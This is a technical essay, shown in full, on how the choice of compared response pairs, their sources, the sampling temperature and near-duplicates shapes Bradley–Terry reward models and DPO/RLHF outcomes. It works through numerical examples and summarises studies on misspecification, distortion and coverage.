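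The implicit reward in DPO, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), then equals (t, −t, 0) plus a constant, where t = βθ. Training can raise the first response relative to the third only by lowering the second, and vice versa, so it can't put both above the third, even though both have higher true rewards.

DPO picks the value of t whose choice probabilities best approximate the true ones, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. As in the earlier decomposition, the divergence averages over the true choices, so it penalises the fit most for giving low probability to choices people often make. If annotators compare only the first and third responses, the true gap is 1 and the fitted gap is t, so t = 1. If they compare only the first and second, the true gap is −1 and the fitted gap is 2t, so t = −0.5. The same method gives the other rows.

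| Pairs that annotators compare | Implicit rewards | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| First and third only | (1, −1, 0) | first, third, second |
| First and second only | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | second, third, first |
| Second and third only | (−2, 2, 0) | second, third, first |
| All three equally often | (−0.43, 0.43, 0) | second, third, first |
| True rewards | (1, 2, 0) | second, first, third |

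When comparisons of the first and third responses dominate, DPO ranks the best response last and makes the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited data and no annotator errors. With β = 1, the trained policy produces the best response only 9% of the time, and its average true reward falls from 1 to 0.85.

Comparing the first and second responses fixes the top of the ranking but still wrongly leaves the third above the first. No value of t puts all three in the right order. The reversal at the top also requires a lopsided dataset. If the other two pairs are equally common, the first response overtakes the second only when comparisons of the first and third make up more than about 65% of the total. This balance is less delicate than the one in the example with A, B and C.

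A separate reward model with a free score for each response would learn (1, 2, 0) from any comparisons that link the three. Reinforcement learning on that reward, with a large β, would then move this policy to t = −0.5. The paper's method, AuxDPO, is meant to reach the same result without a separate reward model. During training, it adds a number to each response's implicit reward, and restricts these numbers to combinations that, if used as the reward, would leave the policy at its starting point.

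In the example, a small change in θ raises the probability of one of the first two responses as fast as it lowers the other's, so adding δ to both rewards creates no incentive to change θ. AuxDPO can therefore fit rewards of the form (t + δ, −t + δ, 0). Matching these to (1, 2, 0) gives δ = 1.5 and t = −0.5. The policy keeps t and drops δ. Because the combined reward fits every choice probability exactly, the fitted values no longer depend on how often each pair appears, provided that the comparisons link all three responses.

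For real language models, AuxDPO uses one auxiliary number per response in the dataset and enforces the restriction only approximately, through a penalty. The paper tested it on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons of how often a model gave the better of two responses the higher score. Training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

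Those are large gains, but they don't show how much of DPO's shortfall came from the frequencies of the pairs. An extra free parameter for each response could also help in other ways, for example by absorbing some of the effect of mislabelled comparisons on the policy.

Ordinary reward models can also go wrong because their class of reward functions is restricted. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, a common design in which developers train only the last layer of a network. In some cases, the fitted reward ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. This can happen even when the training data include every annotator's choice on every pair, because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons and the unanimous pair may have little influence on the total loss.

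### Why a larger network is not a general cure

One good objection to the examples in the last few paragraphs is that modern reward models have billions of parameters and can fit almost any reward. A large enough network could learn (1, 2, 0) whatever the mix of pairs.

Even an arbitrarily large network has to give each response one number, and no three numbers reproduce the choice probabilities for A, B and C. So whether it ranks A or B first depends on how often C appears in the data. Halpern and colleagues state their version of the Borda theorem for this idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a fully expressive reward.

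A network needs different inputs to fit such data. It can also take the annotator's identity, which lets it learn a separate reward for each person or group, or it can take both responses at once, as a preference model does.

This suggests that we can tell the two kinds of error apart by collecting many labels on every pair in a small set of responses and fitting a free score to each response. If the free scores match the choice probabilities but the reward model's scores don't, the problem is in the network or its training. If the free scores don't match them either, a larger network won't help, and the next step is to check whether each annotator is consistent when labeling all the pairs.

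### Labels that come with the pair

Annotators normally judge existing pairs, but some developers build pairs whose label they know in advance. For example, they might pair a strong model's response with a weak model's and record the strong model's response as chosen.

Pukdee and colleagues give a condition under which such data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly: given the prompt, the chosen and rejected responses must be independent. Write p₊(y) for the probability that y is drawn as the chosen response and p₋(y) for the probability that it is drawn as the rejected one. Among recorded comparisons of y and y', the odds that y is the chosen one are

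p₊(y)p₋(y') to p₊(y')p₋(y).

The logarithm of these odds is r(y) − r(y'), where r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). For example, suppose the strong model writes three responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the weak model writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 for the first over the second, 5 to 1 for the second over the third, and 15 to 1 for the first over the third, which is the product of the other two, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

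Even with a correct Bradley–Terry model, this reward measures how much more often the strong model writes a response than the weak one does, not the response's quality. If the weak model tends to use bullet points and the strong one doesn't, the reward will penalise bullet points whether or not readers like them. Using a different weak model changes p₋, and therefore the reward, although the Bradley–Terry model is correct in both cases.

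The Bradley–Terry model also doesn't require the chosen and rejected responses to be independent. Suppose annotators compare only two different responses. The chosen response then determines the rejected one, but a single reward gap still matches the single choice probability. Pukdee and colleagues prove a limited converse. If the choice probabilities fit a Bradley–Terry model, then some dataset with independent chosen and rejected responses has the same choice probabilities, though the responses in the developer's actual dataset may still be dependent.

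Their example of a likely violation is a chosen response made by editing the rejected one. The edited text resembles its original, so the two are strongly dependent. Suppose one editor softens the tone of response A to get B, another adds a missing detail to B to get C, and a third trims C back to A. If the dataset always marks the edited version as chosen, then B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. With equal numbers of each edit, the fitted model gives all three the same reward and predicts that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the first edit makes up half of the data and the other two a quarter each, the model ranks B first, C second and A last.

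If annotators see the original and the edited version without knowing which is which, and are free to prefer the original, editing changes which pairs they compare but not their choice probabilities for any given pair. The warning therefore applies mainly to pairs that developers label automatically. Pukdee and colleagues suggest independence tests for simple settings, but acknowledge that the condition may be difficult to test on high-dimensional data such as text.

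### How far real preferences depart from the model

With enough data, statistical tests reject the Bradley–Terry model on almost every dataset. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested it on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous answers from two language models. They added features that could improve the predictions only by chance if the model were right. The features improved the predictions on all eight datasets, with a p-value of 0.001 for Chatbot Arena.

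A test can reject the Bradley–Terry model even when the model's errors are small. Tang and colleagues also compared how well different systems predicted the next vote in Chatbot Arena. Elo, which keeps one score per model and updates it after each vote, had an average log loss of 0.6607. A table with a separate win rate for every pair of models, which doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption, did slightly worse at 0.6619. They attribute Elo's success on many datasets to sparse data, because a more flexible system needs many games between the same players before its advantage outweighs the noise in its estimates.

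In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found one departure from the Bradley–Terry model in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. They gave each model one score and let the score gap count for more when the two models were related. For the same score gap, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large between versions of the same model as between unrelated models (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab.

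A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. A plausible reason is that similar answers appeal to the same tastes. Someone who dislikes the house style of both models marks both down equally, so the choice depends on the few details that differ.

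Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard. No model moved by more than 8 Elo points, partly because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The effect on head-to-head odds was clearer. On held-out votes, plain scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one would do better to collect direct votes between the two.

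The finding could matter for reward models, because two responses from the same policy are about as closely related as two responses can be. If people judge such pairs more decisively, a dataset of on-policy pairs and a dataset of pairs from different models would imply different reward gaps for the same responses. Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries from 2020. The multiplier for two samples from one policy was 1.17 overall but only 1.02 in the training portion of the data, and people chose less decisively between more similar summaries, the opposite of the Arena pattern. They call the test inconclusive. The Arena multipliers describe whole models averaged over many prompts, so they can't be assumed to apply to responses to a single prompt.

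AI judges, which many developers use in place of human annotators, show violations too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models' own pairwise choices, including choices between moral dilemmas, for *strong stochastic transitivity*. This property means that if a judge picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The Bradley–Terry model implies this property, as do many models that are more flexible. The annotators in the running example violate it, since they pick B over C 80% of the time but A over C only 55%. The language models violated it in nearly every test, by more than noise could explain.

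Some developers of reward models already plan for misspecification. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to preferences that are partly intransitive. Its data pipeline finds labels that form cycles and contradict a reward model trained to agree with people, then corrects them or gives them less weight. Correcting a label changes the recorded choice probability, while giving it less weight changes the pair distribution. When a cycle reflects real disagreement among annotators, the clean-up therefore helps determine which response ranks first.

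## Choosing whose responses are compared

The responses that annotators compare can come from the current policy, an older version of it, another company's model or a public dataset.

In the running example, these sources matter because they produce C at different rates. Suppose the current policy produces A, B and C 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, while an older version produced them 30%, 30% and 40%. The developer fits a reward to unlimited comparisons between responses drawn independently from one of the two policies, then trains the current policy on that reward with a KL penalty of weight 0.1.

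| Source of the pairs | Rewards of A, B, C | Trained policy | Its win rate against the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.87, 0.60, 0 | 93% A, 7% B | 55% |
| Older policy | 0.65, 0.82, 0 | 16% A, 84% B | 49.5% |

Training on the older policy's pairs produces a model that annotators like slightly less than the one before training. The old labels are accurate, but B ranked first because it beats C so often, and that matters little for a policy that rarely produces C.

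In a fixed dataset, C's share also depends on how many versions of each response the collectors included. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding a paraphrase of one response can change the Bradley–Terry rewards of others. Suppose a dataset has three versions of A, three of B and two of C, and annotators see random pairs. C's share is 25%, so A ranks first. Adding one more paraphrase of C raises its share to 33%, and B then ranks first.

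Other models can also write responses that the current policy almost never produces. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so a response that starts with almost no probability usually stays rare even if its reward is high. Comparing such responses helps mainly to the extent that they share features with responses the policy does produce.

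Some developers pair responses from different sources. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) models data collection as comparing a response from the current policy with one from a reference policy. If the older policy in the table were the reference, 39% of comparisons between different responses would be A–B, just above the 5/13 (38.5%) at which A overtakes B.

### The case for on-policy pairs

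The argument for on-policy pairs is short:

1. Training will apply the reward to the policy's own responses.
2. A misspecified fit is most accurate where comparisons are dense.
3. So annotators should compare the policy's own responses.

The claim about accuracy is true on average, though not pair by pair. Imagine a dataset that mixes on-policy pairs with pairs from elsewhere. Let f(r) be the average KL divergence on the on-policy pairs and g(r) the average on the rest, so that the fit minimises w·f(r) + g(r) for some weight w. Raise the weight to w', and call the old and new solutions r₁ and r₂. Each solution is at least as good as the other under its own weight, and adding those two inequalities gives

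(w' − w) · (f(r₂) − f(r₁)) ≤ 0.

Since w' is larger than w, f(r₂) can't exceed f(r₁). More on-policy pairs therefore never make the projected reward worse, on average, at predicting choices between on-policy responses.

The model can still have large errors on frequently compared pairs. With equal shares of A, B and C, all three pairs are compared equally often, and the fitted choice probability is off by 11.7 percentage points on each. The model can also fit a rare pair perfectly. If annotators compare a fourth response only with A, and only once in a thousand comparisons, the model can match that pair's choice probability exactly, because no other comparison constrains the fourth response's score.

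A better argument for on-policy pairs doesn't need the reward to be accurate. When both responses come independently from a policy π, the projected reward ranks responses by their average win rate against π. Halpern and colleagues note that training from π then multiplies each response's probability by a factor that increases with its win rate. On average, π wins 50% of comparisons against itself. Moving probability towards responses with higher win rates cannot lower that average, so the trained policy wins at least half of its comparisons with π.

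This holds for any choice probabilities and any KL weight, as long as the data are unlimited, each response has its own free score and π is also the reference policy. It is not guaranteed when the pairs come from another source, as the 49.5% in the table shows.

### Training moves the policy

The premise that training will apply the reward to the initial policy's responses is true only at the start, because the policy's responses change as it trains.

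Suppose the developer had trained the older policy on its own pairs. The reward fitted to those pairs ranks B first, and with a KL weight of 0.1 the trained policy produces B 84% of the time, A 16% of the time and C almost never. It beats the policy it started from in 58% of comparisons, consistent with the guarantee. But the reward ranked B first because the older policy also produced C, which the new policy almost never does. A policy that always produced A would beat the new one in 58% of comparisons too. Although the pairs were entirely on-policy when the developer collected them, the reward ranks the new policy's two common responses in the wrong order.

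A reward model can be very accurate on its training distribution and still produce a bad policy. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, calls this general problem error-regret mismatch. A low loss on the training distribution guarantees a good approximation only where that distribution has high coverage, and optimisation moves the policy towards areas where coverage may be low.

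The size of this problem depends on how far the policy moves. A large KL weight keeps the policy near the responses that annotators compared, but it also means the policy learns less from those comparisons. Developers can also collect new pairs as the policy changes, choosing the source of the responses each time.

### Bad responses that the policy rarely produces

On-policy pairs contain few examples of rare mistakes. If the current policy produces C only 0.1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, about 20 of 10,000 comparisons include C. With unlimited data, C's estimated reward would be 0.94 below A's, but with only 20 comparisons the standard error is about 0.5, so C's estimated reward could easily be close to A's.

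The KL penalty gives some protection, because C starts out 500 times rarer than A. With a weight of 0.1, the trained policy would produce C as often as A only if C's reward were 0.62 higher than A's, which would take an error of about three standard errors. An error that large is unlikely for any particular response, but a language model has an enormous number of rare responses, and training makes the ones the reward model overrates more common.

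One remedy is to show annotators bad responses on purpose. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists adversarial generators as a possible source of rejected responses, but warns that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about refusals or format and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, including C in more pairs helps establish that C is bad, but it also raises B's reward relative to A's. Raising C's share from 0.1% to 10% gives 90 times as many comparisons with C and cuts the standard error to about 0.05, but it also shrinks A's lead over B from 0.41 to 0.26. A loses its lead when C's share exceeds 2/7.

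So it can be worth including a moderate number of bad responses, and it helps to pair them with the policy's own responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) analyses a scheme that draws one response from the current policy and the other uniformly from the remaining candidates. If C makes up 0.1% of the policy's responses, this scheme puts C in about half of all comparisons. The rest compare A with B, and their share is well above 5/13, so a Bradley–Terry fit would still rank A first. If both responses were drawn uniformly, the fit would rank B first.

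Brodkey and colleagues recommend the scheme for its efficiency. Their algorithm searches for a policy that no fixed alternative beats by much, rather than fitting a Bradley–Terry reward. For m candidate responses, the number of comparisons in their guarantee scales with m − 1 under this scheme and with m(m − 1)/2 under uniform pairs, which is 19 against 190 for 20 candidates. The advantage comes from using fewer labels on pairs in which the policy would produce neither response. It can't come from a better projection, because the algorithm doesn't fit a single score per response. A developer working with free text has no short list of candidates to draw from uniformly, so would need a substitute, such as responses from several other models.

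### How much a mismatch can cost

The examples so far measure success by win rates. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead measures how useful the trained policy is to people on average.

They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that a user with utilities u picks y over y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))). Each user follows a Bradley–Terry model, but the population as a whole usually doesn't. Here and in the rest of this discussion of distortion, β measures how reliably users choose what they prefer, not the weight of the KL penalty. If users pick a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6.

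The *distortion* of a training method is

(highest average utility of any policy within the KL budget) / (average utility of the trained policy),

in the worst case over populations and with unlimited comparisons. The KL budget is a limit on the policy's divergence from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that every solution with a KL penalty is also a solution with some KL limit, and the reverse, so the definition covers ordinary RLHF. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 4 means that users may get a quarter of the utility they could have had.

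Some loss is unavoidable, since comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. If a small minority loves one response and everyone else slightly prefers the others, the group sizes can balance so that every pair splits 50–50, even though the minority's favourite has a much higher average utility. For this reason, no method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

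which is about 2.3 at β = 4.6.

Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and colleagues, achieves this minimum. It searches for a policy that no other policy within the KL budget beats on average. It uses each pair's choice probability directly, so its guarantee holds for any pair distribution that includes every pair.

RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and Gölz and colleagues give an upper bound of order β². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) later lowered the upper bound for the ordinary Borda count to exactly twice the unavoidable minimum, or about 4.7 at β = 4.6. With a KL limit, the source of the pairs matters much more.

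### A loss that grows exponentially

The construction needs three responses. Suppose people ask a tax question and could receive a short summary, a specialist answer about an unusual situation, or a full answer. This example uses simpler numbers than the proof, but the mechanism is the same.

| | Summary | Specialist answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for most users (95%) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
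| Utility for specialists (5%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

At β = 4.6, 68% of users pick the summary over the specialist answer. Against the full answer, however, the summary wins only 4.8% of the time and the specialist answer wins 5.9%. Most users would pick the full answer over either one almost every time, so these comparisons barely reflect their mild preference for the summary, while the few specialists reliably pick the specialist answer.

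Suppose the pairs come from a strong model that nearly always gives the full answer and produces the other two equally often. Once the full answer makes up more than about 94.5% of the model's responses, the specialist answer has a higher average win rate than the summary, so it gets a higher reward. The 68% majority for the summary over the specialist answer has almost no influence, because annotators rarely compare the two.

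This error would be harmless if the trained policy could produce the full answer. But suppose the reference policy is a weaker model that almost never produces it and splits its responses evenly between the summary and the specialist answer. A KL budget of ln 2 is just enough to move the policy from that even split to a single response, but not enough to make the full answer common if it was rare enough to begin with. The reward is higher for the specialist answer than for the summary, so the trained policy gives the specialist answer. Average utility is then 0.05, whereas the summary would have given 0.19.

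In the proof, the minority shrinks as β grows, and the majority's utility for the response corresponding to the summary is 1/β. The ratio between the two average utilities is then e^β/(10β), which is 3 at β = 5, 220 at β = 10 and about 22,000 at β = 15, where the unavoidable minimum is only 7.5.

Two features of the construction make the largest losses unlikely in practice. At β = 10, a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one only once in 22,000 tries, and human annotators are less consistent than that. The reference policy must also almost never produce the full answer. At β = 4.6, the proof uses a probability below one in 10^86. If the probability were one in a billion, a KL budget of ln 2 would still allow the trained policy to produce the full answer about 4% of the time, which alone would add almost as much average utility as the specialist answer provides.

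A developer who trains a small model on comparisons between a much stronger model's responses has a milder version of the mismatch behind the factor of 3.8 in the tax example. Drawing pairs from the reference policy itself would remove the mismatch. In the tax example, the full answer would then rarely appear, and the summary would rank first.

### Pairs that form a chain

The loss can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a sequence of responses, each slightly more popular than the one before it but less useful on average. With three equally large groups of users and β = 5, the sequence begins as follows.

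| Response | Utility for groups 1, 2, 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| Second | 0, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.325 | 51% |
| Third | 0.21, 0, 0.70 | 0.305 | 52% |
| Fourth | 0.51, 0.29, 0 | 0.265 | 55% |

At each step, two of the three groups gain a little and so prefer the change. But the group that liked the previous response most loses everything, which is more than the other two gain together.

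If annotators almost always compare neighbours in the sequence, the fitted reward model can match every common pair, and it gives each response a higher reward than the one before. It predicts that 58% of users would pick the fourth response over the first, but only 44% would. As the sequence grows, the average utility of its last response falls towards zero, and a policy trained on this reward with no KL limit produces only that response.

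A developer who compared each new model only with its predecessor would collect pairs in roughly this pattern. Chatbot Arena gives extra comparisons to new and highly ranked models, which Gölz and colleagues consider a reason for concern. The chain also shows a weakness in the guarantee for on-policy pairs. A policy that beats the previous one may still be worse for users on average, and a long series of such wins can produce a policy that is far worse for them than the first.

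### When the pairs come from the reference policy

Gölz and colleagues left open how large the distortion is when both responses are drawn independently from the reference policy, the most natural form of on-policy collection. They knew only that it is at least about β for large β. Bounding it is difficult because the trained policy depends on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their order.

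Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, have since settled this case for RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within fixed limits. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability in the preference data to its probability under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime of KL strength, the distortion grows in proportion to βB, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is the best possible rate.

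This is consistent with the exponential loss. In that proof, the logarithm of the probability ratio for the full answer is at least about 2e^β, so B itself grows exponentially. Oko and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to the mismatch between the two distributions rather than to RLHF.

This result is the best theoretical support for on-policy pairs when people disagree, but it applies only to pairs sampled from the reference policy. If a developer collects new pairs from the model halfway through training but still penalises divergence from the original model, the pairs no longer come from the reference policy. A distortion of order β limits the worst loss, but the reward may still rank responses incorrectly.

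### Coverage, and the evidence from experiments

On-policy pairs can also help when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, which makes experiments hard to interpret. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, assuming that one reward explains all choices and that the policy class contains the best policy. Under these assumptions, the source of the pairs affects only how quickly the fit converges.

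The speed of learning depends on *coverage*, defined in this analysis as the smallest number C for which the features of responses vary at most C times as much under the best policy as under the policy that supplies the pairs, in every direction. C is large when the sampling policy rarely produces pairs that differ in ways that matter for the best policy. A learner that samples only from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about C · ln(1/ε), because each round produces a policy with better coverage, whose pairs are more informative. Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons as reaching 0.1 offline, but only twice as many on-policy.

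Kim and colleagues also construct a sampler that chooses an informative mix of pairs before training. It removes the dependence on coverage and converges in two rounds. So under a correct model, informative pairs are what matter, and sampling from the current policy is only one way to get them.

In experiments on practical alignment tasks, on-policy DPO outperformed off-policy DPO and improved steadily with each iteration. These experiments can't show whether the gain came from better coverage or from a projection that suits the current policy better, because either would produce it.

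Pukdee and colleagues ran a cleaner test of coverage on their synthetic data with 16 items. They kept the true reward fixed and changed only how often each item appeared as the rejected response, from mostly low-scoring items to mostly high-scoring ones. They adjusted the chosen responses to match, which kept the Bradley–Terry model correct and ruled out misspecification as a cause of poor accuracy. Accuracy was still poor when the rejected responses were too easy or too hard.

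They explain the result with a quantity called *connectivity*. Take two reward functions that the network could express, and let h be the difference between them. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

(average of (h(y) − h(y'))² over the training pairs) / (variance of h over the test responses).

If this quantity is near zero, two rewards can agree on almost every training pair and still disagree about the test responses, so the data can't determine which is right. For a model that fits a separate score for each response, this quantity is equivalent to the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, a standard measure of how well connected the graph is.

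By this definition, on-policy pairs are always well connected to the policy they came from. For any h, the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so connectivity is at least 2 whatever the network. This is guaranteed only for the policy at the time of collection, and training can move the policy to responses with much lower connectivity.

Pukdee and colleagues then measured a variant of connectivity on four public preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs, using frozen features from Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all four rewards on the same UltraFeedback test set, relabeled by a Skywork reward model. The margin in the table is the size of the learned reward gap between two responses.

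| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP comes second, although ranking by margins alone would put it last. Its high connectivity is a plausible reason, but ranking by connectivity alone would put it first. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both. In the synthetic data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it wasn't always good when connectivity was high.

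The comparison uses only four datasets, and they differ in much more than who wrote the responses. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback contains general instructions, a mismatch that Pukdee and colleagues point out. Each training set's labels also come from a different process than the test set's. UltraFeedback's lead of eight percentage points over HH-RLHF could therefore reflect its prompts, its labels, its coverage or the projection, and the comparison does not show how much each contributes.

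To isolate misspecification, an experiment would use the same prompts and annotators for every source and fit free scores to many labels on every pair. As the data grew, differences due to coverage and noise would shrink towards zero. In the running example, the scores fitted to the current policy's pairs and the older policy's pairs would still disagree, with one set putting A ahead of B by 0.26 and the other putting B ahead by 0.17.

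## Setting the sampling temperature and forming the pairs

After deciding which model writes the responses, a developer still has to choose the sampling temperature, the number of candidates per prompt, and the rule for pairing them. All three change the pair distribution, so they can also change the projected reward.

### Temperature and rare responses

So far, C has been a single response. Suppose instead that the policy produces A and B with probability 0.40 each, and ten variants of C with probability 0.02 each. Annotators treat every variant as they treat C and split 50–50 between any two variants. The order of A and B then depends on the combined share of the variants, and B ranks first when that share exceeds 2/7, or 28.6%.

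At T = 1 the variants make up 20% of responses, so A ranks first. At T = 1.2, each probability is raised to the power 1/1.2, or 0.833, before rescaling:

0.40^0.833 = 0.466 for A and for B,

0.02^0.833 = 0.0384 for each variant.

These add up to 2 × 0.466 + 10 × 0.0384 = 1.316. The variants' share is 0.384/1.316, or 29.2%, and B now ranks first.

| Temperature | Combined share of the variants | A's average win rate | B's average win rate |
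|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.5% | 55% | 47.3% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 55% | 52.0% |
| 1.2 | 29.2% | 55% | 55.2% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 55% | 63.5% |

B's lead at T = 1.2 is tiny, but it grows with the temperature. The effect is this strong because each variant is rare. If a single response C had the whole 20%, a temperature of 1.2 would raise its share only to 22%, and B wouldn't overtake A until about T = 3.1.

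The table applies the temperature to whole responses, but developers normally apply it to each token, as *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) does. The table is still right if each of the twelve responses begins with a different token and that token determines the rest of the text. If the ten variants share a first token and diverge later, they count as one option when the first token is drawn. Their combined share at T = 1.2 is then 22%, and A still ranks first.

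Many developers also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of p. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) used a temperature of 0.6 with p = 0.9. If the twelve responses begin with different tokens, adding a cutoff of p = 0.9 at T = 1.2 removes three of the ten variants and lowers the combined share of the other seven to 22%. So two datasets with the same stated temperature can have different pair distributions.

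Real responses can have this shape, with one common answer and many rare ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each at T = 1. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river. The next most common image appeared in 18%, and the rest were spread over dozens of others. (Some responses offered several metaphors, and most of these came from five of the models.)

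### What experiments say about temperature

Most of the evidence comes from DPO, and it explains why developers avoid extreme temperatures. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that raising the temperature barely changed the average reward but widened the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. When the temperature was too low, the two responses were hard to tell apart and the policy learned too little from them. When it was too high, the responses contained too many tokens that the policy would rarely write.

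*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) also found a lower limit, which varied by model, below which repeated samples were largely identical and couldn't form useful pairs. Among temperatures above about 0.9, a small Gemma model did better at the lower ones, where the rejected responses were closer in quality to the chosen ones. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's responses, as scored by a reward model, fell as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 2 to 3.

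These experiments measured the quality of responses and of the policies trained on them. They didn't test the example's prediction that reward models fitted at different temperatures rank the same responses differently, by fitting one model per temperature and comparing the rankings. The predicted reversal affects responses with similar average win rates, so detecting it would take many labels per pair.

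A higher temperature doesn't guarantee that responses differ in ways people care about. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which chatbot responses they preferred, and sampled responses to the same prompts from 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely between secular and traditional values, and between self-expression and security. The models' English responses were almost all secular and self-expressive, even at T = 1. Four samples from one model included a traditional response only 15% of the time, and a response emphasising security 30% of the time. Coverage didn't increase steadily across temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

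Changing the prompt worked much better. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, coverage rose to 60% and 53%. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They then trained models towards each of the four values, using an AI judge to label the pairs. Models trained on independently sampled responses beat the originals only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. The win rate was around 70–90% when the training responses were negatively correlated and came from a single model.

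That is strong evidence that independent sampling can miss preferences that many people hold. But none of the training methods tested fitted a separate Bradley–Terry reward, and diverse sets can change which response such a reward ranks first. If every set contains A, B and C once and annotators compare all three pairs, each pair gets a third of the comparisons. B then ranks first, even if the policy produces C only 10% of the time. The guarantee that training won't lower the win rate against the starting policy also no longer applies, because the responses aren't independent draws from the policy.

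### Near-duplicates

An earlier example showed that an extra paraphrase of C can put B ahead of A. Extra copies of A or B can also change the ranking. If annotators see random pairs from a dataset that contains A, B and C once each, B ranks first. Adding a near-copy of A cuts C's share of the dataset from 1/3 to 1/4 and puts A first, because A's average win rate falls only from 55% to 53.75%, while B's falls from 56.7% to 52.5%. B would also lose its lead if the near-copy were of B instead, since C's share would again fall to 1/4.

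Social choice theorists have studied this problem in elections, where a voting rule is *independent of clones* if adding near-identical candidates doesn't change the outcome. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to reward models. They represent each response as a point in space, such as a text embedding (a list of numbers that a network computes from the text). A fitting method is *robust to approximate clones* if for every tolerance δ > 0 there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one

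- gives the two responses rewards within δ of each other, and
- changes the reward of every existing response by at most δ.

The definition assumes that the choice rates in the data equal the true choice probabilities. With few labels, comparisons involving a near-copy of a response would add information, so the rewards should change.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit fails this test, using an example with three groups of annotators who each follow the Bradley–Terry model. Overall, annotators pick a over b 64% of the time, b over c 64% of the time, and a over c 45% of the time. With all pairs equally frequent, a has an average win rate of 53%, ahead of b with 50%. Adding an exact copy of c lowers a to 51% and raises b to 53.5%, because b does well against c and is now compared with it twice as often. The copy is at distance zero from the original, so the standard fit fails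 whatever the value of ε.

Merging exact copies before training would solve this particular case. For approximate copies, Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted fit. Each response y gets a weight w(y), the fraction of the response space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the dataset. The term for each pair in the loss is then multiplied by

w(y) · w(y').

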